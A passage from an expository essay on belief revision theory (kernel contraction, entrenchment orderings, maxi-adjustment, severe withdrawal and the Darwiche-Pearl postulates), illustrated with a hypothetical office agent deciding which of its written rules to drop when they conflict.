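The two postulates differ when a list is redundant. Suppose the agent has also written r7, which r1 already implies: "If a weekly report contains customer data, the agent does not send it outside." There is now a third kernel, {r2, r7}, and an incision function may select r2, r3 and r7. The agent then keeps r1 but deletes r7. Core-retainment allows this, because r7 and r2 together imply q. Relevance forbids it, because any R′ that includes r1 already implies r7, so adding r7 cannot make R′ imply q.

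Theorists disagree about whether this counts against kernel contraction. David Santos, Bitencourt Matos and colleagues (2018), in *Partial meet pseudo-contractions*, think it does, because the agent loses a sentence unnecessarily. Booth, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction*, favour kernel contraction. They defined another operation, which may return any list that includes everything full meet contraction keeps and fits inside some remainder. This operation turned out to be kernel contraction, and they take the agreement between two different definitions as evidence for it. The agent can avoid the problem by restoring any deleted rule that its remaining rules imply, a variant known as smooth kernel contraction. Restoring r7 makes no difference to the agent's behaviour until it gives up r1.

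Uniformity, the last of the four postulates, applies to two sentences when every part of the list that implies one also implies the other. "No weekly report in English contains customer data" is weaker than q, but exactly the same selections of the six rules imply both. Uniformity therefore requires the agent to make the same change whichever of the two it retracts. Baader points out that an agent can satisfy the other three postulates by picking a remainder every time, yet violate Uniformity by picking inconsistently. It might drop r2 on hearing that an English report contains customer data, but r1 on hearing the same about a report whose language nobody mentioned.

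Recovery fails on written lists. If the agent drops r2 and r3 and later accepts q again, neither rule comes back, because nothing left on the list connects them with q. That is the right result if r2 came from another company's manual, but a nuisance if r2 was a good rule with one bad case.

### Does the wording matter too much?

The main objection to base revision is that its results depend on how the agent happens to write its rules. Suppose the agent stores r3 and r5 as a single sentence: "Do not log the weekly report, and test code changes." Cn(R) is the same as before, but the second kernel now consists of r4 and the combined sentence. If the agent drops that sentence to get rid of r3, it also loses the instruction to test code. Relevance doesn't prevent this, because the combined sentence helps to imply q. Counting the lost rules doesn't prevent it either, because the combined sentence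 counts as one.

David Santos and colleagues make the same point with an example about Cleopatra. If a reader stores "Cleopatra had a son and a daughter" as one sentence and then gives up the belief that she had a son, the belief that she had a daughter goes too, though it would have stayed if the reader had stored two sentences. It seems odd for a rational change of mind to depend on how beliefs are divided into sentences. This cannot happen with a belief set, which is the same however it is written down.

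The usual reply is that wording carries information. Abe and Bob also had the same belief set, yet it was reasonable for them to react differently. David Santos and colleagues accept that people may have entered two statements together because they belong together, but think this depends on the application. An office agent might have the rule "Send the weekly report to the auditor and attach the key to its abbreviations." If the agent stops sending the report, it has no further use for the key, whereas logging reports and testing code are not connected in this way.

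This reply seems right as long as whoever wrote the list meant something by the way it is divided. A language model tidying its notes may combine two rules only to save space, and a later contraction will then keep or drop them together. So a self-editing agent should store one rule per entry, where a rule is whatever it would want to drop as a unit. This matters more for systems that delete by entry number, since they cannot remove half an entry. Claude Code's reminder to merge notes when the index is nearly full works against this advice.

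### Deleting a rule or adding an exception

Even with one rule per entry, deleting rules can remove too much. If the agent drops r2 and r3, it no longer has any instruction to send the ordinary weekly reports it has been sending, which contain only totals. If it drops r1 instead of r2, nothing stops it from sending out customer data of any kind. Adding an exception to a rule could avoid these problems, but Inclusion forbids this on a written list because the rewritten rule was not on the list before.

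Hansson's term for an operation that permits such rewriting is pseudo-contraction. It replaces Inclusion with logical inclusion:

Cn(R ÷ q) ⊆ Cn(R).

The agent may now write a new sentence if the old list already implied it. One method, adapted from a construction by Nebel, adds q → r for every rule r that the agent removes. If the agent removes r2 and r3, this method puts back r2′ and r3′, versions with exceptions that apply only to weekly reports without customer data. Recovery preserves these same versions on a belief set.

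The agent has edited two lines and still has six entries. Together the entries have exactly the same consequences as the AGM contraction that selected nine of the whole belief set's 64 remainders in the previous section, so Recovery holds again.

David Santos and colleagues criticize this recipe, which they think exists mainly to save Recovery. When the reader with the single sentence about Cleopatra gives up the son, the recipe leaves only "if she had a son, she had a son and a daughter", which doesn't help anyone wondering about the daughter. Like Recovery, it also wrongly keeps r2′ when r2 came from another company's manual. An exception is appropriate when the rule was sound apart from the new case, but if the agent has lost its reason for the rule, it should delete the rule outright.

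Weakening rules also does not determine which rule should give way. The agent could just as well attach exceptions to r1 and r4 and leave r2 and r3 unchanged. It would then send the customer data to the auditor and keep no record of doing so.

David Santos and colleagues propose a more general method. The agent first extends its list with certain consequences of what is already there, and then carries out an ordinary partial meet contraction on the longer list. They give three examples of what it might add:

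- The separate parts of a combined sentence. This saves Cleopatra's daughter, and it would save r5 if the agent had stored it together with r3.
- Conclusions from chains of two conditionals. Someone believes that the town of Juazeiro do Norte is in the state of Pernambuco and that Pernambuco is in Brazil. A colleague says that the town is not in Pernambuco. With the extra sentence on the list, the person can still believe that it is in Brazil.
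- "Or" sentences. Someone believes, for independent reasons, that Andy is the mayor's son and that Bob is. The mayor then mentions having only one son. The person can give up both beliefs and keep "Andy or Bob is the mayor's son".

This is ordinary base contraction if the agent adds nothing, and AGM contraction if it adds every consequence. By adding only some consequences, the agent can choose how much the wording of its list matters. One drawback is that the agent adds the extra sentences to its list even when it has nothing to remove. An agent whose notes must fit into 2,200 characters would not have room for many of them.

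Ontology engineers have also moved from deletion towards weakening. *Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening* (2017) compares the two on existing life-science ontologies and presents weakening as the less destructive method. Baader illustrates the advantage with an agent who believes that Ben's parent Jerry is rich and famous, and that anyone with a rich and famous parent is arrogant. The agent meets Ben and finds that he is not arrogant, but it will not give up the prejudice. It could delete "Jerry is famous", but it would lose the conclusion that Ben has a famous parent. It does better to replace that sentence with "Ben has a famous parent", which doesn't say who the parent is.

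Baader calls a repair optimal if no other repair implies everything it does and more. Such a repair doesn't always exist. In an everyday version of one of his abstract examples, a database records that Ann comes from an old family, and that people come from an old family exactly when one of their parents does. It follows that Ann has a parent, a grandparent, a great-grandparent and so on forever. If the first entry proves wrong, a finite repair can keep only finitely many of these generations, and another repair could always keep one more. Approaching an optimal repair step by step can also be slow, and *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (2018) constructs cases in which one method of repeated weakening takes exponentially many rounds.

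Optimal repairs exist for the office agent, but it should not use one. In ordinary propositional logic, a repair that preserves as many consequences as possible is a single remainder of the belief set. It therefore has the defect of maxichoice contraction: once the agent adds the new information, it believes either the affirmation or the negation of every sentence. Baader's examples avoid this because the facts under repair are in a language without "not", "or" or "if". The list with r2′ and r3′ is better because it preserves less than an optimal repair would.

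### Working with a contradictory list

On a written list, where the result does not have to include its own consequences, the Levi identity becomes internal revision, and the agent can also take its two steps in the opposite order:

- Internal revision: R * p = (R ÷ ¬p) ∪ {p}.
- External revision: R * p = (R ∪ {p}) ÷ ¬p.

In external revision the agent briefly accepts both the news and the rules that exclude it. This wouldn't work on a belief set, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. There is therefore only one inconsistent belief set, and an agent that reached it could not tell what it had believed before. An inconsistent list still contains only the agent's earlier sentences and the news. *Reversing the Levi identity* (1993), which introduced external revision, defends it as an intuitively plausible way to change one's mind. It also suits a language-model agent,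 which has both the report and the rules in its prompt before it edits anything. The two kinds of revision have different logical properties in general, but for this report they allow the same nine results.

People often go on using contradictory lists. David Santos and colleagues describe a database which records that an animal is a bird, that it likes the cold and does not fly, and that if it is a bird, it flies. Because the entries contradict each other, the database logically implies every statement, including that the animal does not like the cold. Its users would ignore that inference and still regard the entry about the cold as information. With p on the office agent's list, the kernels of the contradiction are {r1, r2, p} and {r3, r4, p}. Rules r5 and r6 are in neither, so the agent can likewise keep testing code while it works out what to do with the report.

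The agent eventually has to restore consistency. Consolidation, written R!, does this by contracting R by a contradiction, ⊥, so that R! = R ÷ ⊥. This operation doesn't give the news priority over the rules. In semi-revision, the agent adds p and then consolidates, so it may reject p. *Local Diagnosis* describes a version that consolidates by kernel contraction. Since p belongs to both kernels, deleting p alone is enough, whereas an agent that keeps p must give up at least two rules. An agent that deleted as few sentences as possible would therefore refuse to believe that the report contained customer data, even with the report in front of it. A later section considers when an agent may reasonably refuse news.

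Consolidation also does nothing until p arrives, because the six rules are consistent by themselves. To find the problem before then, the agent would have to look for kernels of sentences like q. It would have to check, for each pair of conditions in its rules, whether a single item could meet both and what the rules would then require.

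## How can rules be ranked by how hard they are to give up?

An entrenchment ordering ranks beliefs by how hard they are to give up. When an agent must give up one of two beliefs, it gives up the less entrenched one. Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson worked out the idea in 1988, and it supplies preferences that the AGM postulates leave open. If the office agent ranks r1 above r2 and r4 above r3, then when a weekly report contains customer data, it withholds the report and logs it.

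### The five postulates

We write x ≤ y if x is at most as entrenched as y, and x < y if x is less entrenched than y. The ordering covers every sentence of the language, including those nobody has written down, and must meet five conditions.

| Postulate | In symbols | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z | The comparisons never run in a circle |
| Dominance | If x implies y, then x ≤ y | r1 is no harder to give up than anything that follows from it |
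| Conjunctiveness | x ≤ (x ∧ y) or y ≤ (x ∧ y) | "r1 and r2" is at least as hard to give up as one of the two rules |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, x ∉ K exactly when x ≤ y for all y | Whatever the agent doesn't believe is at the bottom |
| Maximality | If y ≤ x for all y, then x is a tautology | No rule is at the very top |

Doyle (1991) explains the second and third in *Rational Belief Revision*. A belief set contains its own consequences, so an agent cannot give up y without also giving up every x that implies y. Likewise, it cannot give up a conjunction without giving up at least one of its parts.

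These conditions make any two sentences x and y comparable. By Conjunctiveness, at least one of x and y is no more entrenched than x ∧ y. By Dominance, x ∧ y is no more entrenched than either x or y. Transitivity then gives x ≤ y or y ≤ x. The conditions also make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct.

An ordering of this kind determines a contraction. Unless q is a tautology, in which case nothing changes,

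x ∈ K ÷ q if and only if x ∈ K and q < (q ∨ x).

The "or" looks odd, and Rott and Pagnucco (1997) find the definition "rather hard to understand" in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*. It makes more sense if we split x into two sentences, q ∨ x and q → x, which together are equivalent to x. Recovery guarantees that the agent keeps q → x. So x survives if q ∨ x does, and q ∨ x survives if it is harder to give up than q. As Rott and Pagnucco note, this justification is no stronger than the case for Recovery.

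According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entrenchment-based contraction is equivalent to transitively relational partial meet contraction, in which a single transitive preference relation selects the best remainders for every input. It therefore meets the six basic postulates and the two supplementary ones. We can also recover an entrenchment ordering from any contraction that meets all eight. To compare r1 with r2, we ask the agent to give up "r1 and r2". If it drops only one, that rule is less entrenched, and if it drops both, they are equally entrenched.

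### Broad rules and narrow ones

Under dominance, a broad rule is at most as entrenched as each narrower rule it implies. For example, r1 implies r7 from the previous section, which forbids sending out weekly reports that contain customer data, so r1 can never be harder to give up than r7. Likewise, a law of nature is at most as entrenched as each of its instances.

Gärdenfors thought that someone who has to choose between a natural law and a single factual statement should generally keep the law, because it explains more. This advice concerns statements that the law does not imply. "All European swans are white" doesn't imply that the bird in the trap is a swan, so an entrenchment ordering may rank the law above that statement, and the trap's owner may decide that the black bird belongs to another species. No ordering may rank the law above "if this bird is a European swan, it is white",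 because giving up that statement means admitting an exception to the law.

A law explains more than any of its instances, which is in some tension with Dominance, so explanatory value alone cannot be the measure of entrenchment. Dominance seems the better guide for an agent that edits rules. Suppose the company says that r1 is too broad because customers may receive their own data. If r7 ranks above r1, the agent can give up r1 and still withhold the weekly report from the auditor.

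An agent with a written list can do without Dominance. Doyle describes Bernhard Nebel's alternative, epistemic relevance, which ranks only the sentences on the list and may rank them in any way, so the agent doesn't have to check which sentences imply which. Brewka's *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies* goes further and lets two logically equivalent sentences have different priorities if they come from different sources. The copy from the weaker source adds nothing at first, but it becomes useful if the agent stops trusting the stronger source.

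### An unrelated rule drowns

Nobody can rank infinitely many sentences by hand. An agent can, however, rank the rules it has written and derive the rest. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2016), in *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal*, use a ranking of a written list, called an ensconcement, to define an entrenchment ordering. Suppose the office agent ranks its rules as follows, with higher numbers for rules that are harder to give up:

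- Rank 4: r1 (don't send customer data outside) and r4 (log customer data).
- Rank 3: r5 (test code changes).
- Rank 2: r2 (send the weekly report to the auditor).
- Rank 1: r3 (don't log the weekly report) and r6 (meeting notes are in English).

The rank of any other sentence is the highest level n such that the rules ranked n or above imply it. Sentences outside K get rank 0, and tautologies rank above everything else. This ordering meets all five postulates.

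Now the agent contracts by q, the claim that no weekly report contains customer data. Rules r1, r4 and r5 don't imply q alone, but they do with r2, so q has rank 2. A rule x survives exactly when q ∨ x ranks higher than q. If x has rank 3 or 4, q ∨ x ranks at least as high as x, because x implies q ∨ x. The agent therefore keeps r1, r4 and r5. It loses r2 and r3, as it should.

It also loses r6. Here q ∨ x is "if a weekly report containing customer data is also a set of meeting notes, it is in English". The rules ranked 3 or above don't mention language, so this sentence has rank 2, the same as q. The agent selects 12 of the 64 remainders. Nine are the ones it selected in the section on the postulates, and r6 fails in the other three.

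The damage to the belief set is limited, because Recovery preserves a version of r6 with an exception for weekly reports that contain customer data. But if the agent uses the result to decide which lines of its file to keep, it deletes r6 entirely. Customer data in a report is not a good reason to delete r6, though the complaints about notes in Portuguese may be one. The deletion violates Relevance because r6 is in no q-kernel (a minimal set of rules that implies q). Rule r5 is equally unrelated to the conflict and survives only because of its rank.

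Ranking rules can lead to what logicians call drowning, where giving up one rule also removes others of the same rank. *Possibility and Necessity Functions over Non-classical Logics* (2013) gives the example of a database which states that penguins are birds, penguins do not fly, birds fly and birds have wings. The two rules about penguins rank above the two about birds in general. When the fact that some animal is a penguin is added, the database implies that the animal does not fly, but no longer that it has wings. The rule about wings is lost because it has the same rank as the rule that birds fly.

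One remedy is to add the missing information to the ranking. If the agent adds "a weekly report with customer data that is also a set of meeting notes is in English" at rank 3, q ∨ r6 outranks q and r6 survives. Williams and Sims note in *SATEN*, an account of a belief revision program, that the standard method requires the user to specify the independence of beliefs this way. This takes an extra entry for each conflict that each rule should survive, and few agents with many rules would have room for them all.

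It is easier to remove the lowest-ranked rule from each kernel, {r1, r2} and {r3, r4}. The agent then loses only r2 and r3.

Mary-Anne Williams's maxi-adjustment reaches the same result by going through the list from the top. At each rank it looks for the smallest groups of rules that contradict the news together with everything kept from higher ranks, and it deletes all the rules in those groups. For the news p, that this report contains customer data, it works as follows:

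1. At rank 4, r1 and r4 are compatible with p. The agent keeps both.
2. At rank 3, it keeps r5.
3. At rank 2, r2 contradicts p and r1. The agent deletes it.
4. At rank 1, r3 contradicts p and r4, so the agent deletes it. Nothing contradicts r6, which stays.

The order matters when kernels overlap. Suppose the agent has another rule of rank 1, "don't log anything that goes outside". This rule forms a third kernel with r2 and r4. It is the lowest-ranked rule in that kernel, so an agent that treats each kernel separately would delete it. Maxi-adjustment keeps the new rule because, by the time the procedure reaches rank 1, it has already removed r2, which breaks the third kernel.

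Maxi-adjustment is slow because it may have to examine every subset of the rules at each rank. *Anytime Belief Revision* (Williams, 1997) gives a version that can stop early with a usable answer. A faster variant in the SATEN program deletes a whole rank whenever anything in it causes a conflict, but this would again delete r6 just because it shares a rank with r3. With one belief at each rank, the faster variant gives the same result as maxi-adjustment. Williams and Sims advise users to have many ranks with few beliefs in each, though their reason is better performance.

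Ties are awkward for all these methods. If r3 and r4 had the same rank, maxi-adjustment would delete both. Nebel's prioritized base revision, which *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) restates, also starts from the top but keeps a largest possible compatible subset at each rank. When there are several ways to do this, it accepts only what follows from all of them. Doyle objects to this caution, arguing that a rational agent may pick either of two equally good options and that their overlap is often worse than both.

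### Severe withdrawal

Rott and Pagnucco take the opposite view of ties. Their principle of indifference requires equal treatment for beliefs held in equal regard, and a second principle requires better treatment for beliefs held in higher regard. Entrenchment-based contraction violates both, since it can keep one belief and drop another that is at least as entrenched. They propose severe withdrawal, which compares q with x itself:

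x ∈ K ÷ q if and only if x ∈ K and q < x.

Again, nothing changes if q is a tautology. Otherwise, the agent keeps only what ranks above q. The office agent is left with r1, r4, r5 and their consequences. It also loses the exceptions that Recovery preserved.

| Rule | Rank | Entrenchment-based contraction | Severe withdrawal | Maxi-adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 4 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
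| r4 | 4 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| r5 | 3 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| r2 | 2 | Kept with an exception | Lost | Lost |
| r3 | 1 | Kept with an exception | Lost | Lost |
| r6 | 1 | Kept with an exception | Lost | Kept |

For the report in hand, the first two operations give the same answer. Rott and Pagnucco prove that every severe withdrawal leads to the same revisions as exactly one AGM contraction. The results differ a week later, when a report containing only totals arrives. After an AGM contraction, the agent still has an instruction to send that report, but after a severe withdrawal it doesn't. Whether the missing instruction is a loss depends on why the agent had r2.

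The drawback of severe withdrawal is Expulsiveness, the side effect mentioned earlier, by which giving up one belief can remove an unrelated one. It follows from the definition. Any two sentences are comparable, so suppose x ≤ y. Then y < x is false, so the agent loses x whenever it gives up y. If the office agent gives up r5, it also loses r2, r3 and r6. If it gives up r6 because of the complaints, it also loses r3, which has the same rank but concerns logging reports.

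A more detailed ranking does not help under severe withdrawal. The extra entry that saved r6 under entrenchment-based contraction worked by raising q ∨ r6, a sentence that severe withdrawal does not use. Drowning is therefore part of the definition of severe withdrawal, whereas under entrenchment-based contraction it is a flaw in the ranked list. Rott and Pagnucco call Expulsiveness "the bitter pill" that their principles require us to swallow, but an agent with unrelated rules in its file has little reason to accept it. Sten Lindström and Wlodzimierz Rabinowicz suggested that a reasonable contraction should lie between the AGM kind and severe withdrawal, and Fermé, Garapa and Nayak (2024) have since worked out a family of operations in that range, called ring withdrawals.

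### Adding up strengths

So far the ranks only put the rules in order. Doyle shows how a strict order can go wrong. Suppose an agent must give up either one belief or a thousand others, all of roughly equal value, and the single belief ranks just above the rest. If the agent chooses by the highest-ranked belief it can save, it will keep the one and discard the thousand, because no ranking of individual beliefs can express a majority vote.

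Rules can be ranked numerically using Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions. A ranking function assigns each complete description of an item a whole number, κ, for how firmly the agent rules it out. Descriptions that the agent doesn't rule out get 0. The κ of a sentence is the lowest κ among the descriptions that make it true, and the agent believes x with strength κ(¬x). *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting* (Dubois and Prade, 2013) relates ranking functions to several other methods.

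One way to get such numbers from a ranked list is to add up the ranks of all the rules a description breaks. The alternative is to use only the highest rank broken, which is equivalent to the ordering in the previous example.

| Weekly report with customer data | Rules broken | Highest rank broken | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent and logged | r1, r3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sent, not logged | r1, r4 | 4 | 8 |
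| Not sent, logged | r2, r3 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither sent nor logged | r2, r4 | 4 | 6 |

Withholding the report and logging it is the best option in both columns. If only the highest rank counts, breaking r6 adds no penalty once the agent has broken r2, which is why r6 drowned. In the last column, breaking r6 would raise the total from 3 to 4, so the agent keeps r6 and its selection shrinks from 12 remainders to the original nine.

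Strength can also accumulate as evidence comes in. Spohn's rule for changing κ sets the strength of a sentence A to a chosen number n. It shifts all the descriptions that make A true by one amount and all the others by another, which preserves the differences within each group. Since n is the final strength, an agent can make evidence add up by setting n to the old strength plus the weight of the new evidence. If the finance director confirms r2 and the agent gives this a weight of 3, the strength of r2 rises from 2 to 5. Withholding and logging the report now scores 6, while sending and logging it still scores 5, so the agent sends the customer data to the auditor.

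Whether that is acceptable depends on the numbers, and the agent needs more information to set them than to put six rules in order. Sums are also easy to inflate by repeating a rule. If the agent had noted r2 three more times in different words, each time at rank 1, withholding the report would again score 6 and r1 would lose. Evidence can be counted twice in the same way, so the director's confirmation should count only if it is independent of whatever first gave r2 its strength.

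Keeping as many sentences as possible, without weighting them, has similar defects. In an example from Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (2013), *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases*, one sentence is involved in two conflicts, so this method drops it and keeps the rest, however useful the dropped sentence may be. Rewriting a set of sentences as a longer but equivalent set can also change which sentences the method keeps.

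### Where a ranking comes from

All of this presupposes a ranking, and as Almeida and Casals observe, the theory gives little help in finding one. The equivalence with the eight postulates shows that an agent whose contractions satisfy them behaves as if it had an ordering. But an agent still deciding what to drop cannot infer that ordering from contractions it has not yet made.

Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by explanatory value. For rules of conduct, the nearest equivalent is probably how much else depends on a rule. By that measure r1 ranks above r6, because it settles many more cases. Ranking rules by the authority of whoever gave them is easier, provided the agent records where each rule came from. The ranks in the example make sense if r1 and r4 came from the company's data protection officer and r3 came from a colleague who disliked clutter in the log. But as Doyle points out,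 authorities don't address every question.

A record of successes, though it seems more objective, can mislead in exactly the cases where a ranking matters, because a rule usually builds up its record in ordinary cases. Rule r2 may have worked for a hundred reports containing only totals, but that is very little evidence that it will work for a report with customer data. A later section covers agents that keep such a record.

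Doyle lists both recent adoption and long standing among the usual reasons for preferring a belief, so a rule's age can count for or against it. Williams and Sims offer a setting in which the strength of every belief falls by a constant factor after each operation, on the theory that beliefs fade unless reinforced. Existing rules keep their order because they all fade at the same rate, but a new rule of moderate strength can rank above an old one that was once much stronger. An agent using this setting would need to reinforce r1 regularly, or a newer and less important rule could displace it.

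Brewka argues that people start with no fixed ordering and work one out when they need it. In his example, Peter tells a man that the man's girlfriend, Anne, had dinner with someone else. Anne says she was at home. The man has no reason to trust one of them more than the other until he learns that Anne has a twin sister, who went to that dinner. This explains Peter's mistake, so the man believes Anne.

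In Brewka's system, the agent stores facts about its information, such as source and date, along with policies about what to prefer. One policy might favour newer information over older and reliable sources over unreliable ones, with reliability taking priority when the two conflict. The agent can revise these policies like any other belief. Entries can also conflict, for instance when each of two gives priority to the other. Brewka's method then accepts neither and concludes only that one or the other is right.

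The objection that the theory assumes the ranking it needs is therefore correct, but a few comparisons can be enough. For the weekly report, an agent using maxi-adjustment has to know only that r1 outranks r2 and that r4 outranks r3. It could leave r5 and r6 unranked, and it need not compare r1 with r4. Williams and Sims report that in most of their applications, users could set a ranking naturally while designing the system. An office agent that picks up its rules one at a time has no design stage, so it would have to record each rule's source and purpose when writing the rule down.

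### Can an agent combine several criteria?

The criteria will sometimes disagree. Doyle argues that there is unlikely to be any universal method for combining them, and bases this on a theorem that he proved with Michael Wellman. It adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, with criteria in place of voters and possible revisions in place of candidates. If there are more than two options, no method can meet all of these conditions:

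- It accepts any criteria, including ones that leave some options uncompared, and produces a transitive overall order.
- If some criterion strictly prefers one option to another and none strictly prefers the reverse, so does the overall order.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No single criterion always determines the result.
- If any criterion compares two options, the overall order compares them too.

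Combining several criteria by majority vote can leave no best option. Suppose the office agent is considering three responses to the report: withhold and log it (A), send and log it (B), or neither send nor log it (C). The order is A, B, C by authority; B, C, A by recency; and C, A, B by record of successes. A ranks above B on two of the three criteria, B above C on two, and C above A on two, so each option loses to another by majority.

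An agent can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions. It could put the criteria in a fixed order and use the second only when the first ranks neither rule above the other, as Brewka's policy does with reliability and date. Doyle regards this as a form of dictatorship and expects that someone would have to keep adjusting the order by hand. Alternatively, the agent could add up numerical strengths, which the theorem doesn't forbid because it concerns criteria that supply only an order. But somebody then has to decide how to weigh the criteria against each other, such as how many successes count as much as one instruction from the data protection officer.

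The agent could also leave some conflicts unresolved and ask a person. Doyle has no objection to an incomplete order where no criterion applies, but finds it harder to accept where some criteria do apply. For an agent in an office, asking seems reasonable when authority and experience really disagree, as long as this doesn't happen every day.

Doyle mentions another way to avoid the theorem, restricting the kinds of preferences the method has to handle. The theorem applies to methods that must work for any criteria and any options. The weekly report is simpler because the agent can treat it as two separate choices, one between r1 and r2, and one between r3 and r4. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. Three criteria that each prefer one rule in every pair will always produce an answer, and the answers cannot form a circle because the two kernels share no rules.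 Circles become a problem again when kernels overlap so that one rule beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

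## What should happen when edits follow one another?

The office agent uses a ranking to decide which rules to give up when there is a conflict. It then needs a ranking for the next conflict, and the AGM postulates don't specify how to get one from the old ranking and the news. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020) point out in *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* that the postulates settle the result of two revisions in a row only when the second piece of news is compatible with what the agent believes after the first. Otherwise, they leave the result almost entirely open.

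Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl illustrate the gap with an observer who believes that a woman is smart and rich, and who would still believe she is rich even if she turned out not to be smart. Evidence then suggests that she is not smart, and later evidence suggests that she is. Neither piece of evidence concerns her wealth, but the AGM postulates allow the observer to stop believing that she is rich.

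An agent could apply one selection function to every belief set it ever has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this is possible after a small change to the definition of partial meet contraction. But using a single function adds no constraints to those of AGM, so it still allows odd sequences of edits.

### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl proposed four further postulates about a belief state, S, which includes a belief set, B(S), and a ranking of worlds (complete descriptions) by plausibility. In the table, the agent revises first by x and then by y.

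| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Effect of revising by x on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If y implies x, B((S * x) * y) = B(S * y) | Earlier news makes no difference if the later news implies it | Worlds in which x is true keep their order |
| DP2 | If y implies ¬x, B((S * x) * y) = B(S * y) | Earlier news makes no difference if the later news contradicts it | Worlds in which x is false keep their order |
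| DP3 | If x ∈ B(S * y), then x ∈ B((S * x) * y) | If the agent would believe x after learning y alone, it also does so after learning x and then y | A world with x that ranks above a world without x stays above it |
| DP4 | If ¬x ∉ B(S * y), then ¬x ∉ B((S * x) * y) | If learning y alone would not make the agent reject x, neither does learning x and then y | A world with x that ranks at least as high as a world without x still does |

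DP2 resolves the example of the smart, rich woman because it requires the observer to end up believing what they would have believed without the false evidence. It also applies to the colleague who reported customer data and then admitted opening the wrong file. If the agent takes that correction to mean that q is true after all, it must restore all its original commitments, including r2 and r3. An agent that has simply deleted those two lines can't do this.

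### Why a belief set is not enough

Darwiche and Pearl first stated their postulates for belief sets. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, proved that DP2 then contradicts the AGM postulates:

1. Let x be a contradiction and y a tautology. Since y implies ¬x, DP2 gives (K * x) * y = K * y.
2. By Success and Closure, K * x contains every sentence, whatever K was. So (K * x) * y is the same for every K.
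3. By Inclusion and Vacuity, K * y = K for every consistent K.
4. All consistent belief sets would therefore be identical, which is absurd.

Ordinary news causes the same problem. In a variant of the earlier example, Abe believes only that Ms Smith will vote for the steel subsidy, and Bob believes only that she will if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party supports it, they have the same belief set. Then both learn that it doesn't. DP2 requires each of them to believe what he would have believed without the first report, so Abe should expect Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy and Bob should expect her not to. No function that takes only a belief set and a sentence can give both results.

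Darwiche and Pearl responded in 1997 by making revision an operation on belief states, so Abe and Bob can have the same beliefs but different rankings. Freund and Lehmann had instead argued that if an agent has only a belief set, the result of revising it by news that contradicts it should depend on the news alone. This condition is consistent with AGM and implies DP1, DP3 and DP4. But two office agents with entirely different rules would then have to adopt the same beliefs after any news that contradicted both sets of rules. Freund and Lehmann suggest that AGM is the wrong framework for studying repeated revision.

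A written list keeps some information that a belief set loses, which is the advantage Hansson claimed for it. After the first report, Abe's list contains "she will vote for it" and Bob's contains "she will vote for it if and only if the party supports it". When the second report arrives, each can drop the sentence about the party and reach the belief DP2 requires.

Bob's case also shows why the postulates clash with Parikh's axiom, which protects unrelated beliefs. After the first report, Bob's belief set is equivalent to two separate statements, that the party supports the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it. These are unrelated under Parikh's axiom, so Bob must keep the second when he gives up the first, but DP2 requires him to reject the second. Aravanis and colleagues prove that Spohn's method of changing numerical ranks conflicts with the axiom too.

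### Two retractions and a rule that returns

Let a mean that rule A is in force and b that rule B is. The agent starts with both in force and ranks the four possible worlds from most to least plausible: (a, b), (a, ¬b), (¬a, b), (¬a, ¬b). A is harder to give up than B, since the most plausible world without A ranks below the most plausible world without B. The agent then learns that A is not in force, and later that B isn't either.

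There are three well-known ways to update the ranking:

- Natural revision, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible worlds in which the news is true to the top and changes nothing else.
- Restrained revision, which Booth and Meyer (2011) introduce in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, does the same but also breaks any ties among the remaining worlds in favour of the news.
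- Lexicographic revision, due to Abhaya Nayak, moves every world in which the news is true above every world in which it is false. It keeps the old order within each group.

| Stage | Natural revision | Restrained revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (a, b), (a, ¬b), (¬a, b), (¬a, ¬b) | (a, b), (a, ¬b), (¬a, b), (¬a, ¬b) | (a, b), (a, ¬b), (¬a, b), (¬a, ¬b) |
| After ¬a | (¬a, b), (a, b), (a, ¬b), (¬a, ¬b) | (¬a, b), (a, b), (a, ¬b), (¬a, ¬b) | (¬a, b), (¬a, ¬b), (a, b), (a, ¬b) |
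| After ¬b | (a, ¬b), (¬a, b), (a, b), (¬a, ¬b) | (a, ¬b), (¬a, b), (a, b), (¬a, ¬b) | (¬a, ¬b), (a, ¬b), (¬a, b), (a, b) |

The agent believes whatever is true in the top world. Under natural and restrained revision, it therefore believes that A is in force again, although nobody has said anything in A's favour. Under lexicographic revision, both rules stay retracted.

All three sequences satisfy the Darwiche-Pearl postulates. In each column, revising by ¬a leaves (a, b) above (a, ¬b) and (¬a, b) above (¬a, ¬b), as DP1 and DP2 require. Revising by ¬b also preserves the order of the two worlds with b and of the two without it. DP3 and DP4 only prevent worlds that fit the new information from moving down relative to worlds that don't, and no world does so here. The agent can therefore either restore A or leave it out without violating the postulates.

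### How much force should an edit keep?

A returns because natural revision by ¬a promotes only the most plausible world without A, and B holds in that world. Once the agent gives up B, it goes back to its original view that (a, ¬b) is more plausible than (¬a, ¬b). Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, calls such a revision contingent and gives an example where it is appropriate. A postman tells a hunter about a red bird in a thicket. If the hunter finds no bird there, he no longer has any reason to believe in a red one. Similarly, A should return when B goes if a colleague said that A had lapsed because B replaced it, but not if the data protection officer withdrew A for reasons unconnected with B.

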